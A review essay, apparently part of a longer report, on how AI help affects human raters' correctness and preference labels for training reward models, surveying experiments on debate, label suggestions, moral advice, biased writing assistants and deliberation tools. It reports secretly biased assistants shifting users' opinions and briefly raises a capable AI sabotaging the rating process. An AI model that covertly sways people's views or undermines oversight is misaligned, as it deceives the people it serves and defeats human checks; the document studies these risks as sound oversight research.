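Debate did not do as well in Jain and colleagues' study. Raters who saw two opposing outputs were slightly less accurate than raters without help, though the difference could be due to chance, and they were clearly less accurate than raters who saw only quotations. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they may have ignored it. The debate display had twice as much text as any other, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides. Their comparison also differs from the one in debate experiments where the single adviser often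 argues for a wrong answer. A better result for debate in those experiments shows that it is safer than a misleading adviser, but it might still be worse than a few well-chosen quotations.

### Experiments on longer and more practical tasks

Several experiments from 2026 use tasks closer to ordinary professional work. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a source document. Some also saw passages a search program had retrieved from it, and others saw an explanation written by a language model. Both groups worked faster than people who had only the document, but those who saw explanations trusted the answers more and were worse at noticing wrong ones. Jain and colleagues found something similar with web quotations. For more complex questions, having people consult the whole document seemed likely to make them more accurate than either kind of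 help, presumably because a few passages can leave out something important.

Verdict help did better in a legal task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing cases in which one party asks to win because the other never responded. The assistant was more accurate than unassisted people on every legal requirement they had to check, which was not true of the AI on the 280 difficult sentences. People who used the assistant followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

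Help can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people looked for mistakes in the work of an AI that operates a computer. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the AI's assumptions let them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A labelling project that asked its raters whether they liked the display could easily adopt it without making its labels more accurate.

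### Does stronger AI leave raters more to add, or less?

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) followed up the Google DeepMind study with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and a wider range of questions, covering specialist knowledge, long documents, facts that require a web search, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The model was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority vote 49.9%. The best way of combining them reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to tell whether that 0.4-point gain was real. The researchers had already left out one set of short factual questions because the model got 98.3% of them right, which left people almost nothing to correct.

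People were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. If the researchers could have identified all of these in advance, combined accuracy would have been about 78%. But the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions they were. On the deception questions it was no better than chance, so it was just as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

Xu and colleagues also gave people AI help with the questions on which the model was least confident. Showing them the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The researchers call this over-reliance, but it is milder than the effect of verdicts on the 280 sentences, where raters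 did significantly worse than they would have alone. The unassisted group was also allowed to use AI tools, as long as it did not rely on them entirely, so the experiment may understate how much AI help changes people's answers.

Shi and colleagues also tried splitting questions into subtasks, which failed completely on the deception questions. In a conversation about gardening where an AI tutor might have been manipulating its student, the model produced smaller questions about gardening but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Raters who get this kind of help may accurately answer smaller questions that don't address the original one.

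These experiments support the premise that AI help makes correctness labels more accurate, but only under certain conditions. Showing raters the AI's verdicts works when the AI is more accurate than the raters on the items they actually receive. Showing them only evidence can work even when the AI is less accurate, provided that they can check the evidence themselves and are not already good at the task. Verdicts are most likely to do harm when a project first gives the AI all the easy items and then shows raters its verdicts on the hard ones.

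Stronger AI is more likely to make raters' correctness labels more accurate, but it leaves raters less to add. In Jain and colleagues' study, when people rated all 1,918 sentences, no kind of help made them as accurate as the AI. Combining people with GPT-5-mini produced only a tiny gain, which also suggests that raters add little, but the two studies' questions differ too much to establish a trend. If accuracy is the only goal, a project with a good enough AI should eventually stop asking people for most correctness labels.

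There may be exceptions where people and AI make different mistakes. In one of Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, people did slightly better than the model (83.3% to 81.7%), and they tended to catch social manipulation while the model caught technical threats. AI may also struggle to notice missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The remaining seven were all places where Litvak had deleted information. He did not test human reviewers, so we don't know whether people would have noticed the gaps, and he did not count false alarms.

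Jain and colleagues also give a reason to keep people involved that is separate from average accuracy. A sufficiently capable AI might deliberately sabotage the rating process, and people would need some way to notice. A rater who simply adopts the AI's verdict can't provide that check, so a project that keeps raters for this purpose would need to collect at least some correctness labels without AI help, even if those labels were less accurate.

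## Does AI help change preference labels?

Since preference labels have no answer key, researchers can only measure whether AI help changes them. Some experiments compare people who saw an AI's suggestion with people who didn't. Others give different people opposite suggestions and see whether their answers differ. Both kinds have found that answers usually move towards the AI's suggestion, sometimes by a lot. But most of these experiments asked people to do something other than choose the response they preferred.

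### Suggested labels for conversations

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested AI suggestions on paid raters. Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of MIT recruited 410 people through Prolific and collected more than 7,000 annotations. The raters read excerpts from group conversations in which New Yorkers discussed how they had coped with COVID-19 and decided about vaccination. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for themes that interested them, such as mentions of family or friends as a factor in a health decision.

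Five raters read each of 200 excerpts and chose every label they thought applied. One group had no help. The other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4 in one of these forms:

- a line of text below the excerpt, headed "Suggested tags"
- the same line, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- coloured highlighting on the suggested labels in the list of options

The researchers repeated the plain line of text with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with GPT-4 on 200 excerpts from Boston conversations, which had a separate list of 41 labels. The table below shows the share of the AI's labels that raters also chose for the New York excerpts.

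| Raters who had to choose the label | No suggestions (compared with GPT-4's labels) | GPT-4's suggestions | Llama's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

A majority of raters rejected 60% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions, but only 13% to 19% with them. If the suggestions never led raters to reject a label they would otherwise have chosen, the suggestions reversed roughly 70% to 80% of these rejections. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI did not remove the effect, since the overlap between GPT-4's labels and the majority's was at least 81% for every way of presenting the suggestions.

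Highlighting had the clearest effect on unanimity. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's labels, all five raters chose 38% of them, compared with 8% when raters had no help. Agreement rose here because the raters had all seen the same suggestions, although projects often treat agreement as a sign of reliable data.

The usual signs of careless work would not have revealed the problem. Raters took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, although they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Raters with help generally felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They failed simple test questions about as often as raters without help.

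Schroeder and colleagues then used the raters' majority labels to grade the AI models, as a developer might when deciding whether a model can do the task alone. Their measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model suggests labels that the raters reject or misses labels that they choose. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from raters without help and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison, although neither model had improved.

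The change was much larger for some labels than for others. GPT-4's score on remarks about life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81, because raters already mostly agreed with it. On remarks about trust in community organisations, its score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The suggestions also changed what a reader of the data would learn about New Yorkers. Raters without help found four excerpts in which someone based a health decision on data, making this the rarest personal motive on the list. Raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text found 19, making it tied for second most common.

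Using a different AI for each rater might not solve this. Llama agreed more with GPT-4's labels (a score of 0.62) than with those of unassisted people (0.44), so suggestions from both models could push raters in similar directions.

These raters were interpreting what someone else had said, not reporting their own preferences. The community workers who wrote the labels presumably had some idea of what each one meant, so a rater could misapply a label by misunderstanding it, an error nobody can make when reporting their own tastes. The experiment shows how far suggestions can move labels when more than one answer is defensible. But its baseline was unassisted raters, and it had no independent answer key to show whether GPT-4's suggestions made the labels better or worse. People might hold their own tastes more firmly than their reading of a stranger's remark, in which case AI help would move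 preference labels less.

### Telling raters that the AI disagrees

An older study is closer to what preference raters do. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared different language models' answers to 80 questions, which ranged from mathematics and coding to creative writing and role-play. Raters had to choose the better answer overall, considering accuracy, depth, creativity and several other qualities.

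The raters chose first. If GPT-4 had chosen differently, they then saw its choice and reasons and were asked whether these were reasonable. They said yes in 75% of these cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their own choice. So in 41% they found GPT-4's choice reasonable but kept their own, as one would expect from people who know that tastes differ.

The 34% applies only to comparisons where GPT-4 and the raters disagreed. They agreed on 85% of comparisons excluding ties and 66% including them, so changing 34% of the conflicting choices would alter between 5% and 12% of all labels. That is a much smaller change than in the New York experiment. But the raters had already chosen an answer, and a suggestion shown beforehand might have swayed more of them.

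Some changes of mind may not have involved a preference. In one example, a user asked for headlines about bio-energy that were catchy, accurate and careful about ethical dilemmas. GPT-4 wrote that one answer ignored the ethical dilemmas. A rater could check this by rereading the headlines, and someone who then changed their choice may have noticed something they had missed. The 34% includes cases like this along with any in which raters gave up a real preference.

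The study also had no comparison group of raters who reconsidered their choices without seeing GPT-4's view. Some raters would probably have changed their minds anyway, especially if told that another judge disagreed. The 34% is therefore better evidence of raters' willingness to reconsider than of the size of GPT-4's influence.

Developers have since gone further than showing raters a judgment afterwards. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for example, allowed raters to use AI help. Measuring its effect on the labels would require a group of raters who compared the same answers without that help.

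### Advice on moral dilemmas

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested AI advice on moral questions more directly, by giving people opposite advice, in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In December 2022, they asked ChatGPT in several slightly different ways whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. A week later, they showed these answers to Americans who had to judge a runaway trolley dilemma. In the "switch" version, diverting the trolley kills one person and saves five. In the "bridge" version, saving the five requires pushing a stranger into the trolley's path.

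In the bridge version, 63% of people approved of pushing the stranger after ChatGPT argued for it, compared with 25% after ChatGPT argued against it. The advice therefore changed which side had the majority. The effect was almost the same when the researchers attributed the advice to an unnamed moral advisor instead of ChatGPT.

These figures give a rough estimate of k, the adoption rate in the earlier formula. If one group gets an AI suggestion in favour and a similar group gets one against, k equals the difference between the groups, which is 38% here. In the earlier example of two answers that differ in tone, an adoption rate above about 9% reversed a 55% majority.

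The real figure may be lower. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say what the advice was and who had given it, and people who remembered the advice may also have been more influenced by it.

Asking people whether the AI had influenced them was a poor check. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgment without advice. But the judgments people said they would have made without advice still differed according to which advice they had read. If they had been able to discount the advice, that difference should have disappeared. A labelling project that relied on raters to report when an AI had swayed them would probably miss many cases.

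*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) followed up by testing whether ChatGPT's arguments were responsible. The experiment used the bridge dilemma again but removed the reasons from some of the advice. With reasons, 70% of participants approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT recommended it and 27% when it advised against it. Without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%. The advice was at least as influential without reasons, though the differences between the two versions could be due to chance. On this evidence, showing raters an AI's verdict without its arguments would not protect their judgment.

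The researchers suspect that people follow such advice because moral dilemmas are unpleasant and any recommendation lets them avoid working through one. If so, the effect might be weaker for preference raters, since choosing between a curt answer and a chatty one is not distressing. But a bored rater might still accept a suggestion to save effort.

Neither experiment had a group without advice, so they can't show whether the recommendation to push, the recommendation not to push, or both changed people's minds. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) compared 1,814 people in Japan who received advice with 111 who answered the same questions without it in an earlier survey. Half of the unadvised group approved of diverting the trolley in the switch version, and advice moved people in both directions. Only 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger,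 and advice had no clear effect on that judgment. This conflicts with the American results, but the studies also differed in country, wording of the advice and selection of participants.

Ikeda also asked questions much closer to plain preferences. One offered a choice between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year. People who got no advice split almost evenly. AI advice to wait made more people choose to wait, but AI advice to take the money now had no clear effect. Advice attributed to an economics expert shifted choices in both directions.

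Another question asked people to choose between a male surgeon with 20 years' experience and a female surgeon with 30 for an urgent operation. Of the people given no advice, 21.6% chose the man. More people chose him when either ChatGPT or a medical expert recommended him, but recommending the woman had little effect.

So AI advice can change what people say they want for themselves, but doesn't always. A strong majority on one side seemed to protect opinions about the bridge from the advice, but not the choice of surgeon. These comparisons are fairly rough, because the people who got no advice were in a separate, small survey with many more questions. Ikeda found that people who generally worry about making wrong decisions were more likely to say the advice had changed their answer, while trust in AI made no clear difference. That result depends on people knowing when advice has changed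 their answer, and Krügel and colleagues found that people are bad at this.

### Writing with a biased assistant

In all of these experiments, the AI suggested an answer to the question that people then had to answer, but AI help can also change opinions without doing so. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue for one side.

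Afterwards, participants answered a survey without the assistant. Of those who had written with the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The difference is equivalent to about 15% of the people who would not otherwise have given that answer switching to it. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Both effects were small by the usual standards of psychology, but would be large enough to reverse a narrow majority.

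Participants wrote most of their sentences themselves, on average accepting none of the assistant's words in 63% of them. Few noticed its bias. Even when its suggestions contradicted their views, only 30% of participants said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Jakesch and colleagues made the assistant strongly biased to find out what was possible, so an ordinary writing assistant would probably have a weaker effect.

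This matters for projects that ask raters to write down the reasons for their choices. A rater might choose without help and use an AI only to put the reasons into words. The AI would not affect that label, but it could change the rater's views before the next choice.

Larger experiments have since found the same effect on other topics. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included standardised tests in education, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions in a later survey moved towards the AI's position. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned participants about the bias before or after the task,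 and that "nothing helped".

Other warnings may work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in late 2025 and early 2026 in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue them out of views that most economists reject. Some had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed, and it persuaded them less. Perhaps a specific reason to distrust an AI protects people better than general advice to be careful, although the tasks were too different to be sure. A labelling project could hardly use this method, since it would have to tell raters that its own assistant was biased against their political views.

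### Do preferences move more than facts?

Given these results, AI help would probably move at least some preference labels towards the AI's suggestion. The argument for the rule doesn't require people to follow AI more readily on preferences than on facts. But the strength of the effect still matters, because if raters mostly ignored AI on matters of taste, a project might accept a small distortion in return for simpler instructions.

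AI help could sway raters more on preferences than on facts, because they have no source to check a suggested preference against. It could also sway them less, since they know their own tastes without looking anything up.

No experiment described here gave people both factual and preference questions with the same kind of AI help, so the claimed difference rests on weak comparisons between separate experiments. For example, when we apply the formula for adopted suggestions to the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw quotations, reasoning and a verdict behaved as if they adopted the verdict about half the time when it was right and about a quarter of the time when it was wrong. The same calculation for ChatGPT's advice on the bridge dilemma gives between 38% and 54%. People may be less selective about moral advice, since they followed it at a high rate whichever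 option it favoured, but any of three differences between the experiments could also explain the gap. Jain and colleagues warned raters that the AI could be misleading and chose sentences on which it was unsure, while Krügel and colleagues analysed only people who remembered the advice.

A direct test would show raters the same pairs of answers and ask which answer is more accurate and which they would rather receive. Some raters would work alone, some would see evidence, and some would see an AI's verdict on each question. For the preference question, the researchers would have to choose at random which answer the AI recommends, as Krügel and colleagues effectively did. Otherwise, if the AI usually recommended the answer that raters already liked, the researchers could not tell whether it had influenced the raters or just agreed with them.

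## Is a preference label that AI has changed a worse label?

The argument for the rule is that any shift away from a rater's own view makes a preference label worse. This assumes the rater had a view to begin with. If raters often make up an answer because the task requires one, an unassisted label may contain little information about their preferences, and AI help that makes them think might even improve it.

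### Do raters have the preferences they report?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many answers to preference questions don't report a preference. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question varied almost at random over time.

They place raters' responses on a spectrum, from containing no information about the rater's values to containing a lot. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies on a scale of about 100 points. In each example, one rater scored the same exchange more than once.

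| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a need to enter something | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot, which depends on what the rater happens to notice | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or carelessness | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's message |
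| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be forming | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a user's political opinion |

Their diagnostics test for consistency. A rater with a genuine preference should give similar answers when an item is repeated later, when it is reworded without changing its meaning, when the options appear in a different order, and when another item raises the same value. These checks can't reveal that two raters understand the question differently, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look just as consistent as someone who always reads it as "emotionally supportive".

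In PRISM, raters gave scores at least 15 points apart to 20% of the near-identical pairs they saw. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 of these cases in which the exchanges were identical, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. They chose the 44 because the scores disagreed, so the result doesn't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. They also had to decide for themselves whether an exchange gave anyone a reason to have a preference.

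Wording mattered in a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

To test whether this affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small projects by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking their majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they instead count the prompts whose verdict differed from the one given by samples of all raters. There were 17 when they sampled only the more consistent half and 11 when they sampled only the less consistent half. Since flips occurred with either half, some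 may be due to chance.

The less consistent half of raters also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so the effects of inconsistency did not cancel out across raters. However, the study measured inconsistency by comparing how much a rater's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random sets of that rater's scores. A careful rater who scored mild requests lower than serious ones on the same theme would therefore look inconsistent too. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

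### Raters who didn't notice a swapped choice

People may also fail to recognise their own choices. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with a method from psychology called choice blindness. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants one answer on a new page, told them it was the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of the 20 comparisons, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

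Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

But failing to notice a swap is weaker evidence than it may seem. Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer. Another 34.5% fitted the answer the participant had really chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Some participants may have had a preference but forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they preferred, especially since the page didn't show the texts side by side. The swap also came after the choice, so it can't show that the original choice was wrong. The missed swaps do suggest that raters who approve an AI's summary of their preference might not notice if the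 summary had reversed it.

Wu's results on reward models come from a separate experiment that didn't use these participants' labels. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, and trained two small reward models on the result. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average difference between the smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. For the larger model, it took about 33%. Yet with 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on the usual test fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

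In Wu's experiment, reversing the 30% of labels where the two answers' scores were closest nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% where the scores differed most left it mostly intact. Raters' preferences are presumably weakest when the scores are close. If AI help mainly changes those labels, it could harm a reward model more than you would expect from the number of labels changed.

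### Constructed and informed preferences

Psychologists have an explanation for this inconsistency other than carelessness. In experiments from 1971 that Ghafouri and colleagues cite, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose one gamble over another but put a higher value on the one they had turned down. If people had a fixed ranking in mind, their choices and valuations should have matched. Slovic later argued that people construct many preferences when asked for them, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment.

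When a rater has no preference beforehand, AI help can't distort it. Even without AI help, the order of the answers, the wording of the question and the rater's last task all influence the label. A supporter of AI help could argue that it is one more influence, and perhaps a better one than the order of the answers.

Calling a changed preference label better requires some idea of what a good preference is. On the informed-preference view, a good preference is one a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. Suppose a user asks about a mole that has changed shape, and a rater prefers a soothing answer to one that urges the user to see a doctor. The rater would switch on learning that a change of shape can be a sign of skin cancer. If AI help supplied this fact, the preference label would change, and it would be odd to call the new label worse. Shah and colleagues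 take a similar view when they define the aim of amplified oversight.

Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* makes the same point about AI's influence on the public. If an AI gives people accurate information about a policy and they change their views, the change seems beneficial. A model rewarded for leaving people's views unchanged might even stop them from changing their minds when they wanted to.

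The informed-preference view is hard to use as a guide to labelling, though, because nobody can observe what a rater would want under ideal conditions. An AI assistant also has to choose which facts to mention, so it could push raters towards either answer without saying anything false. Nor does the view suit every project. A company that wants to know which answer its customers will like needs the reactions of people who know about as much as its customers do.

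### Can AI help people work out what they think?

The best-known evidence that AI can support deliberation comes from an experiment on political questions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system at Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups, usually of five people, in these steps:

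1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model writes many possible group statements based on these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the statements, and the system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings.
4. The members rank the top statements and write criticisms of the winner.
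5. The system writes revised statements, and the members rank those.

In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member wrote a competing statement, with training and the promise of a bonus if the group preferred it. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not clearly fairer as summaries of the group's opinions. The human writers weren't professional mediators, and the comparison didn't include the round of criticism.

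For preference labels, the more important result is that people's own positions changed. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side, and it rose by about eight points after people used the machine. In one set of groups, the share with all members on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In other groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement didn't change, so reading other people's views was not enough to cause the shift.

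However, members who move towards each other may have learned something or may have given in, so agreement doesn't show that their preferences have improved. Support for the larger side grew in about 30% of rounds and support for the smaller side in 20% to 26%, although the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group. The machine also doesn't check facts, so an ill-informed group could agree on an ill-informed statement.

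Tessler and colleagues checked whether the AI had its own slant and found no clear link between how far a group's statements leaned to one side and how far its members moved that way. They repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and again found more agreement afterwards. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. Nobody outside the team appears to have published a replication.

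Critics have mostly objected to the goal of agreement. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a different concern, which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised in a letter to *Science*. They suggest people may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood its design and thought it was objective.

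People can also endorse a group statement without preferring what it recommends. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay about the machine, defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. A reward model trained on such endorsements would learn what people find acceptable, which may be useful but is not what a preference label normally records.

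The experiment does show that AI can help without recommending an answer. The machine writes a draft based on what people have already written, then returns it for them to criticise. A labelling assistant could similarly ask raters what matters to them and point out when a choice seems to conflict with it. Whether that would improve preference labels is still unknown, since Tessler and colleagues measured improvement only by agreement and approval.

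### Why unstable preferences may be a reason for a ban

Defenders of the rule can accept most of this evidence and draw the opposite conclusion, because raters with weak preferences or none are less likely to resist an AI's suggestion.

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers. Forty have a settled preference, with 30 favouring A and 10 favouring B. The other 60 have no preference and split evenly, so A wins by 60 to 40, a narrower margin than the 75% to 25% among raters with a settled preference. If an AI then recommends B, and half of the 60 undecided raters follow it while the rest still split evenly, B wins by 55 to 45, even though nobody with a settled preference has changed their answer.

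Some evidence suggests that weak preferences are easier to sway. Wu found that language models used as judges were more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their preference was weak, but did not test this in people. Earlier studies that Wu cites found that people noticed 33% to 50% of swaps when the swapped answers concerned their own moral or political attitudes, compared with 9% for AI answers. The experiments differed in other ways, but people may well be harder to sway on views they care about.

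Even without AI help, undecided raters don't always split evenly, as the permissive ratings in PluriHarms suggest, so banning AI help wouldn't make the labels neutral. A project can reduce many ordinary influences by showing the answers in random order or varying the wording of the question, but neither method removes the influence of an assistant that every rater consults.

Labels shaped by one model would also help to train the next, which might then advise the next group of raters. In the earlier example, 30% of raters followed an assistant that always suggested B, which cut the recorded share for A from 55% to 38.5%. If developers train a new assistant on these labels, there are two simple possibilities for what it suggests:

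- It suggests A 38.5% of the time, matching the labels. The recorded share for A then rises to about 50% in the next round and 53.5% in the one after, because most raters still report their own preference. The error shrinks.
- It always suggests whichever answer won. B won, so it suggests B every time, and the recorded share stays at 38.5% in every later round. The error never corrects itself.

The second possibility is closer to how developers use reward models, since training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Real projects also use other data, which could break the loop. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that raters' true preferences stay the same. Wu cites studies in which false feedback about people's choices changed their later choices, and in which reversed answers to political questions shifted voting intentions. If AI help has a similarly lasting effect on preferences,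 even later labels collected without help would reflect it. Wu did not test what happens over repeated rounds of training.

### How could anyone tell that a preference had improved?

Someone who claims that AI help improves preference labels needs a test that doesn't depend on the AI's own values. It would be circular to ask the assistant, or a model trained on similar data, whether raters now have better preferences. Several other tests are possible, though none is conclusive on its own.

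**Stability after a delay.** A project could ask the same raters about the same answers a week or two later, without AI help. If assisted raters went back to what unassisted raters say, the help changed their labels but not their preferences. If assisted labels were more stable, the help might have let raters find a view they could keep, or it might have given them a simple rule, such as always choosing the shorter answer. Stability alone therefore can't show that the help improved the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues say the same of consistency in general. Their cheapest version of the test repeats about 5% of items after at least 20 others, and would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

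**Endorsement on reflection.** Raters could see the choices they made with and without help and decide which they stand by. Rejecting the assisted choice would be a clear warning. Accepting it would mean less, because Wu's participants defended choices they had never made, and people in the experiments by Krügel and colleagues couldn't discount advice they had read. The test would be more convincing if raters didn't know which choice they had made with help and had time to reread both answers.

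**Equal movement under opposed assistants.** A project could randomly give raters an assistant that argues for answer A, one that argues for answer B, or no assistant. Let a, b and u be the shares of each group that choose A. Then

effect of the assistant's side = a − b

shift common to both groups = (a + b)/2 − u

Suppose half of the unassisted raters choose A. If 70% choose A with an assistant that favours A and 30% do with one that favours B, the label depends heavily on which assistant a rater got, and the average stays at 50%. If the figures are 75% and 65%, both groups have moved towards A, by 20 points on average, and they differ by only 10 points. That would suggest that raters noticed something in favour of A whichever side the assistant took.

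A common shift could still come from a bias that both assistants share, even if they come from different companies.

**Comparison with human deliberation.** The Cosmos Institute post describes DeliberationBench, a benchmark that compares AI's influence on people's views with that of deliberative polls, in which people study an issue and discuss it before giving their opinions again. If AI help moved raters in the same direction as a well-run discussion among people, that would be evidence, independent of the AI, that the help had not made their labels worse. But discussions have their own biases, and few labelling projects could afford to organise one for every kind of question.

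Most of these tests compare assisted raters with people who worked alone. If a project let every rater use AI for preferences from the start, it would have no unassisted raters for comparison, so its researchers couldn't tell whether the help had improved anything.

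## Can a preference dataset be divided into factual and value labels?

A project that keeps AI away from preference labels must first identify those labels. It could sort labels by the user's prompt, the field a rater fills in, the separate claims in an answer, or the reasons raters disagree. Each method sorts some labels correctly but has difficulty classifying the overall rating.

### By prompt

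The simplest method is to sort the prompts before raters see them and allow AI help on mathematics questions but not on requests for poems. Developers already divide training in this way. In mathematics, logic puzzles and competitive programming, they can use the result of an automatic check as the reward, but for other tasks they still need human feedback or a substitute for it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot no program can easily verify.

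Automatic checks produce correctness labels that no rater's taste can affect, but these labels cover only what the program checks. A model can reach the right number through an explanation that no student could follow, or write code that passes every test but is unreadable. Automatic checks also take the easiest factual questions away from raters, so the labels still subject to the rule on AI help mix fact and value more.

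The HelpSteer3 dataset gives some idea of how mixed factual and value judgments are. It contains more than 40,000 comparisons of two answers, covering general, STEM, code and multilingual tasks. Raters could search the web but could not use language models. They explained each choice in a sentence or two, and Wang and colleagues counted the explanations that contained a word linked to correctness, such as "accurate", "missing" or "wrong".

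| Task type | Explanations with a correctness word |
|---|---|
| STEM | 62.4% |
| Code | 55.1% |
| General | 49.4% |
| Multilingual | 41.9% |

The shares of STEM and general explanations that mention correctness differ by only 13 percentage points. If task type separated facts from values, nearly all the STEM explanations would mention correctness and few of the general ones would. Some of the overlap exists because general tasks include factual questions as well as stories. The count is also crude, since it misses errors that raters described in other words and includes words such as "understand" that may have nothing to do with correctness. Multilingual explanations were much shorter than the others, which left raters less room to mention anything.

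The task types are easier to compare with each other than with an outside standard. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reported that 12.9% of explanations in an earlier dataset contained a word from the same list. The HelpSteer3 analysis gives 67.7% for explanations from that dataset, so the two analyses presumably counted differently. A language model, used instead of the word list, classified 61.4% of the explanations as discussing correctness.

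Treating a whole subject as factual can mislabel value preferences, and code is an example. HelpSteer3's raters had to consider whether code was correct, but also whether it had enough comments and followed an established style. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the code comparisons alone and tested it on coding questions from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which only correctness counts. The model chose the right answer 54.8% of the time, barely better than guessing, while a model trained only on STEM comparisons scored 66.7%. The researchers suspect that attention to style explains the poor result. If a project allowed AI help on every code prompt, the AI would also advise raters on style.

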